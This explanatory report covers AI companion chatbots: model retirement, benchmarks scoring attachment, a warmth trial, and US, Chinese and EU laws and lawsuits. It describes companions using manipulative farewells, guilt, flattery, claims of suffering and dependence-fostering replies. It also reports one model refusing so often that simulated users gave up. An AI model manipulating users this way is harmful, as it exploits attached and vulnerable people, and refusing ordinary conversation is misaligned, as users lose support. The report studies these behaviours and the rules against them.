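A company that withdraws a model can give notice, let users export their companion, or keep the old version available. The evidence is strongest for continued access. Users who imagined an update that made their companion cold mourned less if they could return to the original. Companies have restored access under pressure. In March 2023, Replika let people who had joined before that February return to the earlier version, including erotic role-play, and OpenAI later restored GPT-4o for about six months.

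Lai concludes that preserving users' choice when a company replaces a model can matter as much as the quality of the new model, and cites earlier research in which people adapted better to updates they could opt into. But an old model may be less safe. GPT-4o often missed the signs of crisis in Keeman and Keeman's conversation with a self-harming 17-year-old, so keeping it for the people most attached to it could leave some of the most vulnerable users with the worse model.

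Advance notice gives people time to save their conversations and say goodbye, but it doesn't prevent the sadness of losing a companion. In the four-week trial, sadness at parting rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Companies have given from about a week's notice (Soulmate) to three months' (Doubao), but no study has compared how people fare with shorter and longer notice.

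Exporting a companion's data helps only users who believe that the companion can move to another app, and only if the new app can retain the imported data. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) quotes a user who repeatedly reminded a character of their shared past because it kept forgetting.

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers that define a model, so keeping them makes it possible to bring a retired model back, but the promise doesn't entitle users to talk to that model.

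### Scoring how companions behave

In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests it runs before releasing a model. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, then about a million people, showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. Such tests let a company catch a problem before release, but outsiders need their own benchmarks to check the results.

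*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025), an early benchmark, uses 368 prompts based on psychological theory and on what users say about their companions. It classifies each model's replies as reinforcing companionship, maintaining boundaries or neutral. Reinforcing replies were much more common in all the models tested, including Gemma-3 and Claude-4. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applies the same measures with three AI judges instead of one.

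A single prompt can't show what a model does when the user keeps pushing. Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026), in *CoMPASS*, therefore had Claude Sonnet 4 play four invented users over as many as 12 exchanges. In some conversations, the user increasingly treated the chatbot as human, professed love for it, relied on it for decisions, or did all three. An AI judge scored every reply from 0 (maintains boundaries) through 1 (neutral) to 3 (actively reinforces the attachment). These are the averages over all 100 conversations with each model, including those where the user did not push:

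| Model | Average score (0 to 3) |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.82 |
| Grok, older fast version | 0.99 |

Models from the same company scored similarly regardless of size, which suggests that the scores depend on the company's training choices, which it could change. The judge was also Claude Sonnet 4, which might have favoured Claude models. GPT-5.2, used as a second judge, ranked the models almost identically, but its highest score was only 2.4 times its lowest, compared with 7.1 times for Claude Sonnet 4. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the scores. All eight were general models available for free in April 2026, and companies have since released newer ones.

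A low score isn't necessarily good for the user. Most conversations with Claude Haiku ended early because it refused so often that the simulated user gave up. Singh and colleagues count that as resistance, but a real person might have felt rejected. *CompanionBench* (2026) gives its lowest mark both for fostering dependence and for a cold "I'm just an AI, please consult a professional". Its top mark goes to a chatbot that declines warmly without promising always to be there. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) includes a test of emotional dependence, run in both adult and teenage contexts, that marks models down for claiming feelings, expressing longing or trying to draw the user back.

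All of these benchmarks score what the model writes. Nobody has yet shown that people who use a better-scoring companion for months end up less dependent or less hurt.

### Warmth comforts people and makes losing it hurt

The four-week trial is the best evidence on how warm a companion should be. It randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the five versions for short conversations every weekday. Compared with the cooler versions, the relationship-seeking ones had these effects, most of them on scales of 0 to 100:

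| Outcome | Effect of relationship-seeking |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | 10.3 points higher |
| Mood after a conversation | 2.5 points higher |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher |
| Emotional and social health after a month | No discernible difference |

Warmth briefly comforted people, but it also gave them more to lose. People found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth, partly because those with a cool version had grown to like it. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a cool one, one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less, a possible early sign of dependence.

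Making a companion slightly less warm may not help. People became most attached to the moderately relationship-seeking version, because they found the warmest one off-putting. Toning down a very warm companion could therefore make its users more attached. The typical model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway from the unaltered model to the version people became most attached to.

The evidence favours a companion that is friendly but somewhat reserved from the start. The coldest version upset more people at parting, but the moderately cool one did not. Companies have a financial reason not to choose a reserved design. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), a field experiment on an AI platform, found that a relational persona increased sessions by about 7% and time spent by about 11%.

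Updating a companion to be more reserved comes too late to prevent dependence in people who already have a warm one, and can make those who depend on it feel rejected. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) complained to an AI that it no longer sent "messages, gifts, flowers, and poems". *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a post by someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion before an update made it distant. The writer knew that it wasn't human, but felt rejected and manipulated, grieved and stopped using it.

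Nobody in the four-week trial switched versions, so the trial can't show whether a gradual, announced change would hurt users less than a sudden one. For existing users, it is safer to remove pressure, such as begging, claims of suffering and promises of "one more thing", before reducing affection. A companion can drop these tactics and stay just as kind.

### How well supported each safeguard is

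In the table, "tested" means an experiment compared chatbots with and without the safeguard and measured an outcome the safeguard should improve. "Indirectly supported" means the evidence comes from a different setting or a related change. "Untested" means the case for the safeguard rests on argument.

| Safeguard | Grade | Best evidence | Possible cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | Tested, in one session | People left sooner | Can feel curt |
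| Less unwarranted agreement | Tested, over three weeks | Slightly more satisfaction with real social contact | Feeling less understood |
| Friendly reserve from the start | Tested, over four weeks | Less sadness at parting, but no gain in wellbeing | Less comfort at first |
| No claims of suffering | Indirectly supported | Such claims prolonged chats, and AI that simulated emotion strengthened belief in its feelings | Some loss of fiction |
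| Refusals that explain the rule | Indirectly supported | Better ratings for general chatbots, if refusals are rare | Repeated reasons stop helping |
| Time limits | Indirectly supported | Slightly less loneliness after a paid break from AI | Loss of support |
| Encouragement toward other people | Indirectly supported | Texting a fellow student reduced loneliness | Can sound like a brush-off |
| Continued access to an old model | Indirectly supported | Less mourning after an imagined update | The old model may be less safe |
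| Gentle wording of disagreement | Untested | Inference from research on rejection | The point may not get across |
| Reminders that it is an AI | Untested | Knowing the source did not cancel the effects | May deepen isolation |
| Break prompts | Untested | None specific to companions | Interruption |
| Advance notice and export | Untested | Users' accounts of shutdowns | A longer wait for the loss |

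## What laws and regulators require

Most laws on AI companions require the companies that offer them to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to refer suicidal users to a crisis line. Several US states went further in 2026 and restricted how a companion may praise a minor or respond when the minor tries to leave. The restrictions take effect in 2027, so as of December 2026 nobody knows how well they will work.

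*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counted twelve states with AI companion laws by September. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. New York and California have since passed additional, stricter laws. The table lists the rules that matter most for approval, rejection and goodbyes.

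| Rule | Starts | Whom it protects | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 | Everyone | National authorities |
| New York's first companion law | 5 November 2025 | All users | Attorney general |
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | All users, with extra duties for known minors | Injured users |
| China's rules on humanlike AI | 15 July 2026 | All users | Government agencies |
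| Washington's HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | All users, with extra duties for minors | Attorney general and some injured users |
| Oregon's SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | All users, with extra duties for minors | Injured users |
| New York's Article 48 | 1 January 2027 | Minors | Attorney general |
| California's Adam's Law | 1 January 2027, most duties from 1 July | Minors | Public prosecutors, harmed children and their parents |

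### Laws that rely on disclosure

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers any AI system that gives humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts customer service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants. A general-purpose chatbot can meet this definition even if nobody designed it for companionship, but the boundary is unclear. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that people could disagree about whether repeated customer service chats count as a "sustained" relationship.

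California's SB 243 requires operators to disclose that a companion is an AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human, so an app that advertises AI girlfriends may never have to. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them they are talking to an AI, and every three hours it must remind them of this and suggest a break. It must also try to prevent the companion from producing sexually explicit images for them or urging them to engage in sexual conduct. All operators need a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater.

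SB 243 doesn't mention praise, rejection or goodbyes. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*, an earlier version would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companions from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, which is how slot machines keep people playing. Technology trade groups opposed the bill, and the final law doesn't include this requirement.

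New York's first companion law also relies on disclosure. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours after that. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) also requires operators to have a suicide protocol.

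States differ mainly in how often they require reminders and for whom. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists five states, including New York and Colorado, that require them every three hours for everyone, and four that require them that often only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require them every three hours for adults and every hour for minors.

The average Character.AI user spends 80 minutes a day on the service and would never see a reminder that appears every three hours. More frequent reminders might not help much either, since people in experiments reacted to approval and rejection from AI even when they knew it was AI. Michal Luria, who studies chatbots at the Center for Democracy and Technology, says in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) that very few users are unaware that they are talking to an AI. Disclosure can help those few,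 but it doesn't protect users from guilt or flattery.

### Laws that restrict praise and pressure

Washington and Oregon have the rules that most closely match the research on manipulative farewells. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) applies its strictest duties when an operator knows that a user is a minor or aims the companion at minors. The operator must take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that start or prolong an emotional relationship. The law's examples include:

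- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to end a conversation, cut down or delete her account;
- giving excessive praise designed to create attachment or prolong use;
- prompting her to come back for emotional support;
- asking her to spend money to keep the relationship going.

Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) has a similar rule on goodbyes, which also covers other attempts to arouse guilt or sympathy. It restricts "rewards or affirmations" meant to reinforce minors' behaviour or maximise their time with the companion. The law protects users the operator has reason to believe are minors, not just those it knows to be. But it covers fewer products. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) explains that Oregon's law applies to chatbots that behave in specific ways, such as remembering the user and asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, whereas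 the Washington and California laws cover anything capable of a humanlike relationship.

Oregon and Washington also differ in who can sue. Oregon lets people claim $1,000 per violation for any real injury. Washington enforces its law through its consumer protection act, which requires private plaintiffs to show harm to their business or property. A teenager in Washington who felt guilty every night but never spent any money would probably have to rely on the attorney general to sue.

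California's second law, SB 1119, is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. OpenAI, which Raine's family is suing, supported it, as Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators that admit minors must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from doing any of the following with them:

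- praising or flattering them out of proportion to the context;
- claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion;
- claiming to understand them because of a special relationship;
- encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support;
- discouraging breaks or suggesting that they need to return often.

The law also sets defaults that only a parent can change. Sessions are limited to one hour and daily use to two. The companion sends no push notifications and doesn't use past conversations in new ones, although users aged 16 and over can resume a saved chat. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue over actual harm, but emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress.

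Eichen and Leong (2026) stress in *Adam's Law* that operators can no longer avoid these duties by not asking users' ages. Operators must either determine every user's age or give every user the protections for minors. An operator that excludes minors only has to check ages and publish how it does so, which may be the cheapest option for a small company.

Adam's Law repeals SB 243's duties towards known minors, apparently from 1 January 2027, but most of its new duties don't begin until 1 July. For those six months, California would seem to have fewer specific rules for minors than it has now.

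New York's Article 48, which the governor signed on 28 October 2026, goes furthest. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) applies to almost any generative AI that holds a conversation. With minors, such a system may not flatter, make emotional appeals, present anything as its personal opinion, or imply that it has emotions or a relationship with the user. It also may not use personal matters that a minor told it in an earlier session or more than twelve hours earlier. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and can ask for the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and the algorithms trained on it.

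Colorado requires operators to take reasonable measures against responses that simulate emotional dependence. In August 2026, its attorney general published draft rules for judging those measures, partly by how well an operator tests and monitors its product. Connecticut forbids operators to offer minors a companion that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions. California's governor vetoed a similar bill, AB 1064, in 2025 because he feared it would amount to banning minors from using chatbots. Arizona's governor vetoed a companion bill in June 2026.

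### How well the rules match the evidence

The table applies the four newer laws to behaviour that researchers have studied. Its entries apply only to minors and are interpretations of the texts, since no court has yet ruled on them.

| What the companion does | Washington | Oregon | Adam's Law | New York's Article 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts hurt at a goodbye | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
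| Promises "one more thing" at a goodbye | Unclear | Probably allowed | Unclear | Probably allowed |
| Praises the user lavishly | Prohibited if designed to create attachment or prolong use | Prohibited if meant to reinforce behaviour or maximise time | Prohibited if disproportionate | Prohibited |
| Calmly takes her side in a quarrel | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Probably prohibited as sycophancy |
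| Turns cold after an update | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, but the operator may have to assess the risk first | Allowed |

All four laws would stop a companion from telling a 15-year-old that it will be miserable without her. But the promise of one more thing, the most effective tactic in the experiment with Jessie, arouses curiosity rather than guilt or sympathy. A prosecutor in Washington or California could argue that it discourages breaks. Oregon seems to have no rule that fits. The laws therefore deal better with the tactics that already annoy users and drive customers away than with the one users don't resent. Julian De Freitas told Karpas that regulators may want to define what is acceptable when people fail to notice a tactic.

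A simpler rule would cover every tactic by barring the companion from giving a user a reason to stay when she says goodbye, unless her safety is at risk. Regulators could check compliance by repeating the audit of farewells.

Rules against "excessive praise" have a similar weakness. They cover gushing compliments, which users seem to discount, but not the plain agreement that users seem to accept. New York's ban on sycophancy could cover both, but the law doesn't define sycophancy. To enforce it, the attorney general would have to establish how much a companion should have agreed with a user about a quarrel, and researchers still disagree about which human baseline to use.

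The laws barely address rejection. The closest thing to a safeguard is in Adam's Law, which requires operators to assess the risk of severe emotional harm to children before releasing a substantially modified companion, and to take reasonable steps to reduce any risk they find. An update that made an affectionate companion cold could count as a substantial modification. The duty wouldn't apply to a company that closes its service, because it isn't releasing anything.

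Some of the new protections could feel like rejection. A 15-year-old in New York who has confided in a companion for a year may find in January that it no longer brings up anything she told it last week and won't call itself her friend. Adults have grieved after comparable changes. Neither New York's law nor California's requires operators to warn users or phase in the change. Operators could still choose to warn them with a notice explaining that the law changed for everyone under 18.

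The experiments on farewells and the longer trials of agreement and warmth studied adults, while the restrictions on manipulation protect minors. Lawmakers have good reasons to be more cautious about children without waiting for a trial on them. But the best evidence of an effect is in adults, who mostly get only a disclosure and a crisis line under these laws.

Adam's Law requires independent audits by 2029 but exempts operators with revenue under $500 million until 2032. Character.AI's estimated revenue is far below that, so it would probably be exempt, as would most companies that make only companions. The first audits would cover the largest general chatbots, which have many more users but were not included in the audit of farewells.

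### China and the European Union

The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on humanlike interactive AI in December 2025, and the final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft covered services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with the public in mainland China, whatever the user's age. It addressed users' attempts to leave a conversation more directly than any of the American laws. Providers of emotional companionship would have to offer a convenient way to leave, let users leave without obstruction, and stop the service promptly when a user asked to end it by button or keyword. That wording would cover a chatbot that promises one more thing to keep a user from leaving, as well as one that pleads with the user to stay.

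The draft also prohibited providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact or induce addiction, and from harming users' mental health through verbal abuse or emotional manipulation. Providers would have to remind users, especially those who showed signs of dependence, that they were talking to an AI, and suggest a pause after two hours of continuous use. Unusually, the draft also required providers that withdrew a feature to handle the loss properly, for example by giving advance notice. When the final rules took effect, Doubao gave its users a transition period, but Qwen did not.

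To apply such rules, companies have to monitor users' emotions closely enough to recognise dependence. Users may reasonably not want this, particularly in countries where the authorities can demand a lot of data from companies.

The European Union's AI Act has no special rules for companions, but Article 5 bans certain AI manipulation of anyone. The ban applies to a system that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if it meets three further conditions:

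1. It materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
2. It leads them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
3. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

A parallel ban covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. National authorities can fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

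A manipulative farewell might well meet the first two conditions, since people in the experiment stayed after saying they were leaving. The third condition, significant harm, is much harder to prove, because a single short delay doesn't amount to it and nobody has measured the effect of repeated delays. The Act's ban may therefore cover a companion that talks someone out of seeing a doctor but not one that only makes it unpleasant to log off. A separate provision requires providers to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious.

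The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act that could fill the gap, since it is meant to address manipulative interfaces and addictive design in consumer products. The Commission consulted the public in 2025 and planned to publish a proposal in late 2026. The proposal would create no duties until the European Parliament and the member states agreed on it, which usually takes years.

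### Federal bills and investigations in the United States

Congress was still considering several chatbot bills in September 2026, according to Tobey and colleagues. One of the strictest is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. As introduced, it would ban AI companions for minors, require companies to verify users' ages and make chatbots disclose regularly that they are not human. Adults could still encounter the manipulative farewells that the ban would keep from minors, and the bill would give them only the regular disclosures as protection.

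The federal government has also tried to limit state AI regulation. According to JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026), an executive order of December 2025 directed the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so companies still have to comply with state laws unless a court or Congress intervenes.

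In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots: Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and the owner of Character.AI. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they create and approve characters, and how they test for harm to children. The answers could show whether a company knew its characters were begging users to stay. The commission issued the orders under its power to conduct studies, so they did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Of the six apps in the audit of farewells, only Character.AI belonged to a company on the list.

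States have sued under their own consumer laws. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot harmed children and deceived adults. Suits like this don't depend on companion laws, so states can bring them before most of those laws take effect.

The Italian regulator whose order preceded Replika's 2023 change fined the app's maker, Luka, €5 million in 2025. It found that Luka had lacked a valid legal basis for processing users' data, had given them inadequate privacy information and had had no effective age checks when the regulator first intervened. These findings concern data protection, so the case set no rule about what a companion may say to someone who is attached to it.

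### Lawsuits by families

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that the app was defectively designed and had drawn him into an intense emotional and sexual relationship with a character. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for some claims and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

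Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the case and several others brought by families. Because of the settlements, no court decided whether the companion had caused the death or whether a company is liable for fostering dependence.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thinking and that OpenAI designed it to validate users and foster psychological dependence. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. This case is the more relevant one for sycophancy because it concerns a general assistant that a teenager came to confide in.

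Even a strong case of this kind would be poorly suited to addressing everyday manipulation. Lawyers take on cases with grave harm and an identifiable victim, and then have to separate the chatbot's influence from everything else in a troubled person's life. They would not sue because a chatbot delayed someone's bedtime by a minute. Statutes that set a fixed sum per violation, such as Oregon's, make smaller harms worth suing over, especially if many users can sue together.

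### Objections to regulation

Under the First Amendment, American courts are suspicious of laws that restrict speech because of its content, as a ban on flattery does. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, partly because games communicate ideas. Defenders of the chatbot laws can answer that a company's interest in keeping a customer online deserves less protection than a novelist's work, and that states may regulate deceptive commercial conduct, such as a companion falsely claiming to be lonely to prolong its use.

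This answer is more convincing for some provisions than others. Washington's rule on goodbyes applies only once the user has said she wants to leave, and the companion can still discuss loneliness at other times. New York's ban on personal opinions restricts ordinary conversation about films or politics, and seems much more likely to fail in court. The Florida judge's early ruling offers only limited support for either provision because it did not settle the question.

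An adult who enjoys a jealous, clinging lover in fiction may want one in an app, and may resent a legislature deciding that this is bad for her. The newer US laws mostly respect that choice by limiting their strictest rules to minors, but the rules still affect adults. In New York, an operator may offer the features prohibited for minors only to people it has determined are adults, and it may not take a user's word for her age. Those features include a chatbot stating personal preferences, so she may have to pass an age check before it can name a favorite film. New York softens this by requiring a choice of age-check methods, including at least one that either does not rely on government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator.

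For adults, a default setting would interfere less than a ban. Companions could answer every goodbye neutrally unless the user had turned on a more dramatic response, such as a jealous lover's, in the settings.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that New York's law makes it hard to tell "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) criticized Washington's bill for similar vagueness before it passed, and called for testable requirements based on concrete product features. A company that can't tell what is illegal may remove all warmth from its chatbot to be safe, which would hurt users who are already attached.

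The complaint is fair about "excessive praise" and "emotional dependence". It is less fair about goodbyes, because the coders in the audit of farewells almost always agreed. Rules that depend on a company's purpose are harder to apply. An Oregon plaintiff would need the company's internal records to show that affirmations had "the purpose of" maximising a minor's time. Colorado's draft rules suggest a partial solution, which is to judge whether a company tested for the problem and fixed what it found.

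Regulation can take away a companion that someone loves. The OECD's *Emotional Harm After Replika AI Chatbot Removes Intimate Features*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies Replika's removal of erotic role-play as an incident that harmed users. An AI wrote the classification, so it carries little authority, but it illustrates how a change that regulators might welcome can itself count as a harm. Some users also lost their companions because of China's rules.

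How much users lose depends on what a law prohibits. A ban on guilt-tripping users when they say goodbye removes a few sentences and leaves the companion's name, memory and affection intact, while bans on memory, opinions and any suggestion of a relationship remove most of what makes it a companion. Lawmakers who want these broader bans for minors could reduce the distress by requiring several months' notice and a chance to save conversations, which companies have sometimes offered voluntarily.
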